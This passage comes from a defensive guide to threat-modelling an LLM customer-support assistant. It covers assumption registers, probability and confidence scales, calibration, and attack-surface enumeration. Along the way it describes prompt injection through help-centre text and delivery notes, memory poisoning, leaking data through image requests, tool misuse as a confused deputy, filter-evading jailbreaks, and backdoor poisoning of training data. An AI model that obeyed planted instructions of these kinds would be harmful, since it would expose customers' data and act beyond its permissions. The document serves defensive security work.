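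| A2 | Order lookup (a) is read-only and (b) returns only the logged-in customer's orders | leaves out (a) changes to orders through the lookup tool and (b) disclosure of other customers' orders through it | Order tool and order records |
| A3 | Only the retailer's help-centre editors and the vendor's index engineers can add or change text in the help-centre index | leaves out instructions that outsiders plant in the index | Help-centre index |
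| A4 | The chat window loads no images from outside sites | leaves out leaks of customer data through image requests | Dashed arrow from the chat window to an unnamed website |
| A5 | The model changes only after the retailer receives notice | keeps using earlier test results to rank prompt injection until a notice arrives | Rented model |

The second table shows what supports each condition and who has to follow it up. The team leaves the confidence field empty until its members agree on a scale.

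| | Evidence so far | Consequence if wrong | Owner | Check | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | One customer sees another's address, or receives a reply that an attacker has shaped | Security engineer | Ask the vendor's architect how the system separates customers; with permission, plant an invented detail in one test account and look for it in another | 1 April |
| A2 | The brochure mentions answers from order records | A stranger cancels orders or reads delivery addresses | Head of order systems | (a) The database administrator reads the account's permissions; (b) the vendor shows which software sets the customer's identity | 15 March |
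| A3 | The brochure mentions the help centre but not who can edit the index | An outsider's instructions reach every customer whose question brings up that text | Help-centre manager | List the accounts with write access; ask the vendor which pages and comments the index copies | 15 March |
| A4 | None | Customer data reaches a stranger's server without a click | Website manager | Read the page's rules on image sources in the browser; ask the vendor whether the chat window can override them | 15 March |
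| A5 | The contract names the provider but doesn't settle the question of notice | The team relies on tests of a model that no longer runs | Purchasing manager | Ask for the notice terms in the vendor's agreement with the provider; repeat the saved shopping questions | Monthly |

A1 holds if the assistant has no memory, and also if it has one that keeps customers' data separate. It does not rule out an attack in which a malicious order note enters a customer's own memory and affects that customer's next conversation, so that threat stays on the list.

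A2 contains two claims, though an entry should normally contain one. The team keeps them under one number because both concern the same tool, but gives each its own letter, effect and check. The administrator's answer would settle (a) but provide almost no evidence about (b), since an account with read-only access may still be able to read every order in the database. If refunds go through a separate tool, A2 doesn't rule out any threats to that tool.

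The team had decided to treat the order tool as able to change orders until they learned otherwise, and recording A2(a) in the register is not evidence that the tool can't. Threats that involve changed orders therefore stay on the list, marked "depends on A2(a)", and the team will remove them only if the administrator confirms the permissions.

A4 matters because the address in an image request can carry text. An attacker who got the assistant to write such an address could put a customer's details in it.

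A5 supports ranking the injection threat lower, but it does not rule out any threat. A low success rate in last month's injection tests supports the lower ranking only while the same model is answering.

None of the five entries describes an attacker, a gap the retailer's register shares with most of the assumptions in the study. The team might, for example, be relying on attackers not knowing the system prompt. It can add that as an entry, or it can assume that attackers have read the prompt and list the threats that follow. If the second assumption is wrong, the team has only spent some time on unlikely threats, whereas if it wrongly assumes that the prompt is secret, it may never consider those threats at all.

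### Faults in wording

The team needed several attempts to write A3. The first was "Help-centre content is trusted", which omits who trusts the content and why. No observation could clearly refute it, and a manager could read it as a description of the retailer's attitude.

The next version, "Only staff can write to the help-centre index," is much better because someone can check it, but it doesn't specify whose staff it means or what counts as writing. If help pages show customers' comments and the index copies whole pages, any customer can put text in the index without having an account on it. The final version names the two groups and refers to text in the index, so a copied comment would show that the condition is false. It still leaves some threats, since an editor could act maliciously or lose a password to an attacker.

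Published examples contain similar faults. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a post by the security consultant GTKlondike, lists eight assumptions about a hypothetical LLM application. It was an early attempt and invites discussion, so the list is useful mainly as a sample of what people write without a template.

One entry records the assumption that the application around the model enforces "proper" authentication and authorisation. Two reviewers could check different things and both report that the controls were proper. Words such as "secure", "sanitised" and "sufficient" have the same problem. A better entry would name the control and the attack it is meant to stop, for example that the chat service rejects any request without a valid customer login.

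The same entry contains a second claim, that the application does not enforce these controls between the model and other internal components. The first claim excludes threats from people without access, and the second adds threats from a manipulated model. If a reviewer marked the entry "false", a reader wouldn't know which claim was wrong or which threats to reconsider.

Some other items on GTKlondike's list aren't assumptions in the sense used here. The decision to ignore denial of service is a scoping decision. "Unfettered LLM API access" is a threat and belongs on the threat list, where someone would have to decide what to do about it. The item on stored conversations works well because it gives both a condition and its effect. The assumed condition is that the application keeps conversations for debugging and for improving future models, and the effect is that the analysis will consider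 users' privacy.

None of the eight has an owner. The application is hypothetical, so there is nobody to appoint, but a real team that copies the list will have no owners listed either. Entering "the vendor" or "security team" helps little, because everyone in the group can think a colleague has sent the question. The retailer's A5 could easily stay unanswered for a year because the purchasing manager might consider it a technical matter and the engineers might consider it a contractual one. It would come up again only when the assistant began to behave differently.

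## Assigning and combining confidence levels

The retailer's team still has to fill in the confidence field for its five entries. The register also needs a field for the probability that each assumption is true. Corallo and colleagues concluded from their interviews that security assumptions have a probability of violation, which seems useful for estimating how secure a system is. A1, the assumption that customers' sessions share no memory, is already either true or false, so its probability describes the team's uncertainty, not variation in the assistant.

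### Probability and confidence

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) define probability as an analyst's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and confidence as how strongly the analyst believes that this estimate has a sound basis. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning with high confidence because a rigorous study shows an even race, or with low confidence because the analyst knows nothing about the race.

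New results should change an estimate based on many tests less than they change a guess. Suppose a retailer's team wants to know how likely a vendor's filter is to block the next malicious instruction in a help page. The team may have tried 200 such instructions, with the vendor's permission, and found that the filter blocked 120, or 60%. Or an engineer who has read about similar filters may have guessed 60%. If the filter then blocks only two of the next ten, the tested estimate falls slightly, to 58% (122/210). If the guess deserves as much weight as five trials with three blocks, it falls to 33% (5/15).

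If the 60% comes from testing, the team should act now. The filter lets through two instructions in five, and another morning of the same tests won't change that estimate much. If the 60% is a guess, the team should spend the morning testing before deciding whether to pay for another safeguard. If the team had to decide at once and could learn nothing more, standard decision theory would treat the two figures alike. As Friedman and Zeckhauser explain, expected utility depends on the probability and not on how reliable the evidence for it is.

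An assessor can divide confidence into three parts and act on each: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could move the estimate. When the evidence is weak, the assessor can look for a better source, and when opinions differ widely, colleagues can compare their reasoning. If one email to the vendor could move an estimate from 0.7 to 0.1, the team should send it before doing anything expensive. In survey experiments, national security professionals considered all three parts when they evaluated decisions, and novices could tell the parts apart.

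Analysts disagree about whether a high probability can go with low confidence. The US National Intelligence University (NIU 2024, based on information up to April 2019) says it is nonsensical for analysts to judge that an invasion is almost certain tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts, so Hayden gave the judgement low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike.

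The invasion example sounds absurd because invasions are rare, so only strong evidence could make one almost certain. Other statements can be almost certain from general knowledge alone. Nobody on the retailer's team has seen the vendor's prompt assembly step, but every LLM application needs one, so the team could reasonably give a probability of 0.99 that it exists. It is harder to decide whether confidence in that estimate is low, because the team has no evidence from this system but new information is unlikely to change the estimate. Each confidence level therefore needs a written reason beside it.

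### Scales an assessor can borrow

Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades, and their scales are free to use. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), defines the terms used in American intelligence reports. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick. The table also includes a version of the American scale from OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for sharing threat information between security tools.

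| ICD 203 term | ICD 203 band | UK term | UK band | ICD 203 scale as given in STIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 0–9 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 10–19 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% | 20–39 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | 40–59 |
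| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% | 60–79 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% | 80–89 |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | 90–100 |

Neighbouring probability bands in the American scale, ICD 203, share their end points. The British scale has gaps between its bands, and an exactly even chance falls into one of them. STIX cites ICD 203, but its bands are different. A probability of 42% is "unlikely" under ICD 203, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and a "roughly even chance" in STIX, so a register that expresses probabilities in words needs to name its scale.

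Both countries rate confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but it doesn't define the levels. NIU found that agencies applied different criteria and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The British guidance is more useful to an assessor. Its analysts consider the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last criterion suits LLM products well because a vendor can replace a model overnight. The analysts then write down what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise confidence.

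The Admiralty system, which many threat-intelligence analysts use, grades the source and the information separately. *ADR-0033*, a software project's design record, explains that source reliability runs from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6, and that improvised methods often merge the two. Separate grades are useful because a normally reliable engineer can be wrong about a particular permission, and a carelessly written brochure can be right about it.

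STIX 2.1 has a single confidence field, in which the creator rates from 0 to 100 how confident they are that the data are correct. The standard sets out how tools must convert this number to other scales. On the simplest scale, 0 is "none", 1–29 "low", 30–69 "medium" and 70–100 "high". The conversion for Admiralty credibility grades is as follows.

| Admiralty credibility grade | Value stored in STIX | Values shown as this grade |
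|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 | 80–100 |
| 2, probably true | 70 | 60–79 |
| 3, possibly true | 50 | 40–59 |
| 4, doubtful | 30 | 20–39 |
| 5, improbable | 10 | 0–19 |
| 6, truth cannot be judged | none | none |

These conversions merge the two judgements that the register should keep apart. A tool can display the value 70 as "likely", which is a probability, or as "high", which sounds like a statement about evidence. If the team stored a guess of 0.7 for A1 as 70, a colleague's software could show high confidence in an assumption with no evidence behind it. If one tool stores "high" as 85, another could display "confirmed by other sources" for a claim that nobody has confirmed. A contributor to the standard's mailing list warned of this problem (OASIS, 2016). The conversions also drop the source's letter grade because, according to the security firm dogesec, STIX has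 no simple standard way to carry the full Admiralty code.

The retailer's team decides to record each probability as a number, state its confidence using the British ratings, and give a reason for each rating. Its entry for A1 reads: "Probability 0.7. Low confidence: nobody at the vendor has explained how the system separates customers." A3, which limits who can add text to the help-centre index, gets 0.6, also with low confidence. Both numbers are invented for this example, in which they represent the team's guesses.

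### How readers interpret the words

Many assessors would prefer to write "likely" for both entries. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. According to an analysis of the answers in *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026), the median for "likely" was 75%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 60% to 85%. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all the phrases, from 25% to 80%. Its median was 60%, well above the official British band. The participants were volunteers, mostly British or American and highly educated, so answers from readers in general may vary more.

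The quiz gave no definitions. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether definitions help. The researchers showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Each person was randomly assigned to one of four formats and, for each sentence, gave the lowest, best and highest percentage they thought the writers meant. The researchers then measured how much these ranges overlapped with the ICD 203 bands. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% would together span 19 percentage points and share 10 of them, an overlap of 53%.

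| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had a link to the table ever opened it. Probably few readers will look at a key to the terms at the back of a threat model either, so the numbers should appear beside the words. People's best estimates also varied more for the negative phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 points compared with 13 for the positive ones. "A1 is likely to hold (0.7)" is therefore safer wording than "A1 is unlikely to fail".

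In both studies, the typical reader put "likely" near 75%. If the team described A3 as "likely" without giving its confidence of 0.6, a manager would probably assume something closer to 0.75.

### Calibration

A clearly stated confidence level can still be wrong. An assessor is well calibrated if, among all the statements they rate at 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measured calibration among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In each survey, they estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgements in all.

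Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The bias was larger at the top of the scale, so the officials were especially prone to believe things that were false. Most gave percentages, but a random subset used terms such as "likely" and showed much the same bias, so using words instead of numbers doesn't fix overconfidence.

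The officials were answering a quiz rather than judging software, and they had less time and less at stake than in their real work. Earlier studies of real intelligence forecasts reached conflicting results. The article cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's analysis of 1,514 Canadian forecasts, which were, if anything, too cautious. The survey is probably a better guide to numbers called out in a meeting, as most first entries in a register are, than to numbers reached after a week of checking.

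Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The retailer's team can also score its own estimates with the Brier score once it learns the answers. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. At 0.7, A1 would score 0.09 if it proved true and 0.49 if it proved false. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Five entries are too few to show a bias, so the team would have to collect scores over several projects.

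### Thresholds

The team still has to decide when an assumption is good enough to rely on. *Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018) describes a method based on decades of reviewing system designs at America's National Security Agency (NSA). The designer gives each assumption a confidence value, such as low, medium or high, and may set a required threshold on the same scale. The design needs more work wherever an assumption falls below its threshold. Each change to the design, such as adding wireless access to a wired network, can create new assumptions or undermine old ones, so the designer reassesses every value, including those that had already passed. The design is finished only when every value meets its threshold.

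For the retailer, a design change might be a new release from the vendor or a colleague turning on email replies. Unlike the NSA's designers, the team can't redesign a closed component until the values rise, but it can ask questions, run tests or add its own control. Loscocco and colleagues advise designers to move trust to the mechanism that most deserves it, since some assumption always remains. The team can do this by restricting the order tool's account in the retailer's own database, though it then assumes that the database enforces its permissions.

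The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. Its single value combines probability with the quality of the evidence, and Loscocco and colleagues leave the designer to choose the threshold. They also present the method as drawn from experience and admit that its benefits are hard to quantify.

One way to set a threshold for excluding a threat is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysing a threat properly costs €2,000 of staff time and prevents the harm, while wrongly excluding it costs €20,000 on average. If the exclusion is correct with probability p, its expected cost is (1 − p) × €20,000, which is less than €2,000 only when p is above 0.9. With an average loss of €200,000, p would have to be above 0.99. The loss is itself an estimate, but the calculation shows why excluding a threat requires a much higher probability than "more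 likely than not".

The team sets a threshold of 0.9 for any exclusion that protects customers' data and requires at least moderate confidence in every assumption behind the exclusion. The second condition guards against overconfident guesses, given how often the officials' 90% statements were false. Loscocco and colleagues would let thresholds vary with how the system is used, so the retailer could accept lower ones for a trial with invented customers.

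### Combining A1 and A3

Some exclusions depend on more than one assumption. The team's threat T1 is that one customer's text reaches the model while it serves another customer. The text could travel through shared memory, which A1 rules out, or through the help-centre index, for instance in a copied comment, which A3 rules out. The team can exclude T1 only if both assumptions hold. (Another customer's order notes arriving through the order tool would be a separate threat, under A2.)

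The probability that both hold is

P(A1 and A3) = P(A1) × P(A3 given A1).

If A1 and A3 are independent, learning that A1 is true doesn't change the probability of A3, and the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Under ICD 203, an exclusion that relies on both assumptions is therefore "unlikely" to be correct, even though each assumption is "likely".

The team has no evidence that assumptions A1 and A3 are independent, but it can still set limits on the probability that both hold. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical assistants that fit everything the team knows, A1 fails in 30 and A3 fails in 40. If no assistant has both failures, 70 have one failure and both assumptions hold in the remaining 30. If A3 also fails in all 30 assistants where A1 fails, both assumptions hold in 60. The probability that the exclusion is correct is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6.

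| How A1 and A3 are related | Both hold | Only A1 holds | Only A3 holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Shared cause (example below) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

Even the upper limit is far below 0.9, so T1 stays on the list. The upper limit always equals the probability of the least likely assumption, so no amount of certainty about A1 could justify the exclusion while A3 remains at 0.6. If the team could raise both to 0.95, at least one would fail in at most 10 assistants out of 100, and the exclusion would reach 0.9 however the two are related. Long chains are much harder to defend, since five independent assumptions at 0.9 each have only a 0.59 probability of all holding.

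When excluding a threat depends on several assumptions, a cautious rule is to give the exclusion the lowest confidence level among them, since confidence levels can't be multiplied. The exclusion of T1 therefore has low confidence.

### Shared causes

A1 and A3 probably aren't independent, because both depend on how carefully the vendor built its product. Suppose the team thinks the vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless. A1 has a probability of 0.9 and A3 of 0.8 if the vendor is careful, but 0.5 and 0.4 if it is careless. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, but the chance that both hold is now half of 0.9 × 0.8 plus half of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.46.

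The shared cause slightly strengthens this exclusion, but it also raises the probability of a double failure from 0.12 to 0.16. Where the retailer relies on two safeguards and needs only one to work, assuming independence therefore overstates the protection.

A single design decision can also make one assumption true and another false. A vendor that wants its assistant to learn from old conversations might save them as example answers in the help-centre index. It may then have no need for a shared memory, in which case the same decision makes A3 false and A1 true.

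Entries can also share evidence. The entries for A2 and A3 both cite the vendor's brochure, so both lose their support if the brochure describes an older release. The team should give each source a label and write that label in every entry that uses it, so that a search finds all the entries to reassess. To find links that no label shows, the team can ask of each pair whether it would still believe one as much after learning that the other was false. In the example with the careful and careless vendors, learning that A1 is false should lower confidence in A3 from 0.6 to about 0.47.

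### The objection of false precision

Many professionals distrust such numbers. PHIA prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure can make them look more precise than they are. NIU reports a similar complaint from critics who regard confidence levels as a statistical tool that analysts have misapplied. The retailer's 0.7 could be criticised in the same way, since it isn't based on any measurement.

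The objection is right that a number can get separated from its explanation. Someone may copy 0.42 into a risk score, and six months later it will look like a measurement. People also don't seem to think in such fine steps. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five. The team should therefore round its estimates to the nearest tenth, use finer steps only near 0 and 1, and never copy a probability without its confidence level.

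But words don't remove the imprecision, because readers turn "likely" into a number anyway, and different readers choose different numbers. Words also can't be combined, so a team that had written "likely" twice might well have excluded T1. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that people often defend vague language by arguing that precise probabilities could bias decisions, a claim that researchers had rarely tested. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose members at first disliked adding figures such as "1/10" to their judgements, because the figures might look scientifically calculated. Over an eight-year trial, the members got used to the figures, which drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

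The team can also check whether its imprecision matters. If A1 could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and A3 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability that T1 is correctly excluded could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. That range is almost too wide to be useful, but all of it is below 0.9, so the team can keep T1 on the list without better numbers.

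## Listing the attack surface when some parts are unknown

The retailer's team could analyse T1, the threat that one customer's text reaches the model while it is serving another customer, because the team's diagram showed two routes for that text. If there is a third route that nobody drew, the team left it out of the calculation. To look for such routes, the team needs a list of every place an attacker could use, including places it can't inspect and some that may not exist.

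### Entry points, exit points, channels and stored data

An attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something into a system, get something out of it or alter what it stores. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing gave a formal version for ordinary software in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They write the attack surface as ⟨M, C, I⟩, three sets of things that an attacker can use:

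- M contains entry points, the pieces of code that take in data from outside, and exit points, the pieces that send data out.
- C contains channels, the connections through which an attacker reaches that code, such as a network port.
- I contains untrusted data items, meaning stored data such as files or records through which an attacker can pass data in or out indirectly.

In the support assistant, the code that accepts a chat message is an entry point, the code that sends the reply is an exit point, and the web connection is a channel. The delivery note on an order is an untrusted data item, because a customer types it at the checkout and the assistant may read it weeks later. (An outgoing channel, as defined for LLM systems here, is wider than Manadhata and Wing's "channel". It covers the whole route out, including effects such as a refund.)

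The definition needs two adjustments for this system. In ordinary software, the code that reads a stored item limits what the item can do, so a date field normally yields a date or an error. A model may treat any sentence in its prompt as an instruction, so every free-text field that can reach the prompt belongs in I. Manadhata and Wing also identified the members of their sets largely by analysing source code. The retailer's team can't read the vendor's code, so its list has to include things that an attacker might be able to use, with a note beside each saying what is uncertain.

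### Tracing text in and effects out

The team starts with the prompt. Apart from training, outsiders can influence the model only through what it reads there, so tracing each part of the prompt to its source shows who could plant an instruction.

1. List every kind of text that prompt assembly might join.
2. Trace each kind back to whoever could have written it. A trace ends at a person or a company, not at a database.
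3. Trace the model's output forward, through the software that acts on it, to each store it reaches and each effect outside the system.
4. When output reaches a store, find out what reads that store later and start another trace there.
5. For every element on the way, record who can write to it, who can read it, how long its contents last and whose authority it carries.
6. Mark each answer observed, stated, assumed or unknown. Stop when new traces add no elements.

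A method from the chipmaker Intel provides a checklist for step 1. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) divides a model's input into the user's message, earlier conversation, added material such as retrieved documents and system prompts, tool descriptions, and tool results. The retailer's team had not thought of tool descriptions. Someone writes them, and the model reads them in every session that offers the tool.

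In step 2, the team revises the entry for order records. It had written "retailer's staff" under who can write to them, but customers fill in some of the fields, as do people who send a gift with a message. In step 3, the team notices that the vendor probably keeps a copy of the assistant's reply to the customer, and that nobody has drawn a conversation log. In step 4, the team asks what reads the log. The reader might be support staff, a quality-checking program or a future training run.

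Authority is the hardest thing to record, because text has no permissions of its own. The team therefore records who wrote the text and which account's permissions the model could use if it obeyed the text. For example, a delivery note comes from a stranger who can't open the order database, but the order tool logs in to that database with the vendor's account. An attacker who writes such a note could gain the permissions that the vendor's account has and the attacker lacks. This is another case of the NCSC's confused deputy, a term that OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) also uses.

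The team keeps an unknown element on the list until it has enough evidence to remove it. Removing an element excludes every threat that passes through it, so the team applies the threshold it set for exclusions on which the protection of customers' data depends. A written explanation from the vendor's architect, together with a test in which a planted detail failed to reappear, might meet that threshold, but "We saw no sign of a memory" does not. The team can also narrow an entry without deleting it, for example if evidence shows that the index exists but copies no comments.

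The list can fill with speculation, which the team limits by following its rule for placeholders. Leaving out a row can make the team miss a whole group of threats, which is worse than asking the vendor about a row that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Starting from known attacks

The traces show where an attacker could act but not what attackers do there, which published catalogues of attacks can help a team work out. A team that works attack-first takes each known attack and looks for a place in its own system where it could succeed.

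OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the most familiar catalogue of security risks in these systems. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. Supply chain risks are fourth, and the poisoning of data or models is fifth. The next three are unbounded consumption (exhausting resources or running up costs), misinformation, and hidden context exposure, which broadens the former entry on leaked system prompts. The last two are weaknesses in the numerical indexes that many retrieval systems search and careless handling of the model's output.

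OWASP's ranks are a poor guide to what a team may leave out. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the ranking gave 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and 25% to data from 6,639 incidents. Prompt injection came first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach public databases. The number would also be low if victims never noticed or reported attacks.

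OWASP (2026) maps the ten risks to other catalogues, including its own list for agentic applications. A crosswalk that OWASP (2026) announced in September connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. The mappings are useful because the LLM list treats the model as one component of an application. The project's leaders refer readers to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream effects. The retailer doesn't know whether its assistant fits that description, so it has to use both lists.

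OWASP's earlier guide to agentic threats describes 17 threats and lists the relevant ones under a series of questions, including whether the agent decides for itself which steps to take and whether it relies on stored memory. The team can't answer either of these questions yet. If it treats "unknown" as "no", it skips the memory threats, including one in which an attacker fills a customer-service system's shared memory with false refund policies. A1 would exclude almost exactly this attack. The team should follow the "yes" branch wherever it lacks an answer. It also needs the LLM list, because the agentic guide mostly defers to that list on retrieval.

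MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. As Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe its use, the assessor checks each step of an attack for a weakness in the product that would let someone perform it. If every step has one, the attack is in scope. With a closed component, the assessor may find no weakness only because they can't look inside, and so rule out the attack without good reason. To avoid this, the assessor can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each step and drop an attack only on a well-supported "no".

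*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) compares these catalogues with a separate list of entry points into agents. ATLAS has techniques for direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned retrieval, poisoned memory and misuse of tools, but no direct equivalent for an attack that spreads from agent to agent. OWASP's 2025 list had no dedicated category for agent memory or for messages between agents. The comparison uses OWASP's 2025 numbering, which is already out of date. The fifth risk was output handling in that edition and is now data and model poisoning, so a threat model should cite OWASP's risks by name and edition.

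*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) is a shorter aid, a mnemonic modelled on STRIDE for the parts of a system that call an LLM. The questions in the table are invented for the retailer.

| PHANTOM-B threat | A question the team can ask now |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whose text could reach the model? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a returns policy? |
| Anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person) | Do staff expect it to feel bound by "never reveal an address"? |
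| Non-explainability | Who would have to explain a refused refund, and from what records? |
| Training issues | What can the vendor tell us about the model's training data? |
| Over-reliance | Which actions take effect without a person checking them? |
| Missing security engineering | Did the vendor threat-model the ordinary software around the model? |
| Biases | Do customers who write poor English get worse answers? |

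Most of these questions concern how people use the assistant, so the team can make progress on them without the vendor's diagrams. Shostack intends the threats to prompt thought, not to categorise findings, and leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats. He still recommends STRIDE for the whole system. He rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use and ATLAS as hard to learn and use, which is plausible, though he is judging his own tool. Because the list is short, it has no letter for memory, retrieval or tools, so a hurried team could get through all eight letters without asking who can edit the help-centre index.

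Catalogues also tend to split one attack into several entries. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile content that arrives through a tool, corrupts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action. A catalogue could list this as three separate threats. The paper proposes recording, for each threat, the part it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent on which someone has tested it. The 22 studies it examines for test evidence, all with public code or data, concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. A threat may therefore lack a published test only because the researchers behind these studies haven't tried it.

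### Starting from assets

Intel's method uses the opposite order. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues first work out what an attacker could do to each valuable part of the system, then check which known attacks this would make possible. They sort the parts into eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details or explanations of outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, validation or monitoring results, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model's design and training).

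For each asset, an attacker may have one or more of nine capabilities. The method derives these from the usual security properties, with four for confidentiality, four for integrity and one for availability. The examples are invented.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A vendor's engineer reads the system prompt |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Another of the vendor's customers sees part of the prompt on a settings page |
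| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties | An outsider identifies the model from its answers |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | A network operator counts calls to the model |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part | Someone with a stolen password rewrites the system prompt |
| Make limited changes | Change some parts, or only in certain ways | An editor alters help pages that a colleague reviews |
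| Influence | Affect it indirectly | A false help page distorts the assistant's answers |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | A delivery note enters the prompt |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | A script uses up the month's quota |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition because teams often think of access only as reading or writing. A customer who can't read or edit a prompt may still be able to get a sentence into it.

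Two rules help trace an attacker's capabilities through the system. First, control over a component usually gives a weaker capability over the whole. For example, a customer who can put any text in a delivery note can make arbitrary changes to that field, but can only contribute to the complete prompt. Weaker access does not necessarily mean less harm, because a single contributed sentence may be enough to redirect the whole reply. Second, control over one asset gives indirect power over the assets that depend on it, so someone who can change a model's input can influence its output.

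The team then compares its list of capabilities, which the method calls the adversary's footprint, with a library of attacks that gives the minimum capabilities each attack requires. For instance, a backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger during training and uses it later. It requires the ability to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the inputs. If the footprint includes both capabilities, the attack is in scope. Otherwise the team records which one is missing, and this can go into the assumption register as the reason for excluding the threat. The published procedure doesn't check that a single attacker holds all the required capabilities, so the team should note who holds each one.

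### Closed components

The retailer can't examine how the provider trained the rented model. Assuming that attackers control every part of the model would make analysis impossible, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have the assessor state which capabilities an attacker might have gained before the component arrived, and justify any limits on those capabilities. To justify a limit, the assessor can cite evidence such as records of the component's origin, the producer's reputation, and properties of the component, such as wide use and study by independent researchers.

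For the rented model, this gives three statements. Outsiders can indirectly inspect the model by questioning it through the chat window. They may be able to contribute to its training data, since developers collect text from public websites. Shostack cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, so the volume of training data is no reason to dismiss the threat. Finally, outsiders can't alter the model's weights directly, which the team enters in the register as A6.

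The only support for A6 is the provider's reputation. A large company has more to lose than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, but its reputation is little evidence about which version is behind the assistant or how the vendor connects to it. The team therefore gives A6 low confidence and can't yet rule out tampering with the weights. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this step "quantifying" assumptions, but it produces a category of access rather than a number, so the team still has to add the probability and confidence level required in the register.

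### The enterprise retrieval case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to Enterprise RAG, a system that answers employees' questions from company documents, email, chat and technical databases. Software extracts the text, converts it into numerical representations of its meaning and stores these in a vector database for retrieval. Filters check content before the prompt is complete and after the model replies.

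The case study names seven assets and discusses a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to write a suitable query, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer. Because the databases are strongly protected, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that the filter is the weak point and that defensive work should focus on it.

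But the case study mostly uses plain terms such as "read", "write" and "execute" in place of the nine capabilities. The finer vocabulary exposes another route. Suppose an outsider emails an employee, and the system indexes that employee's mailbox:

| Asset | The outsider's capability |
|---|---|
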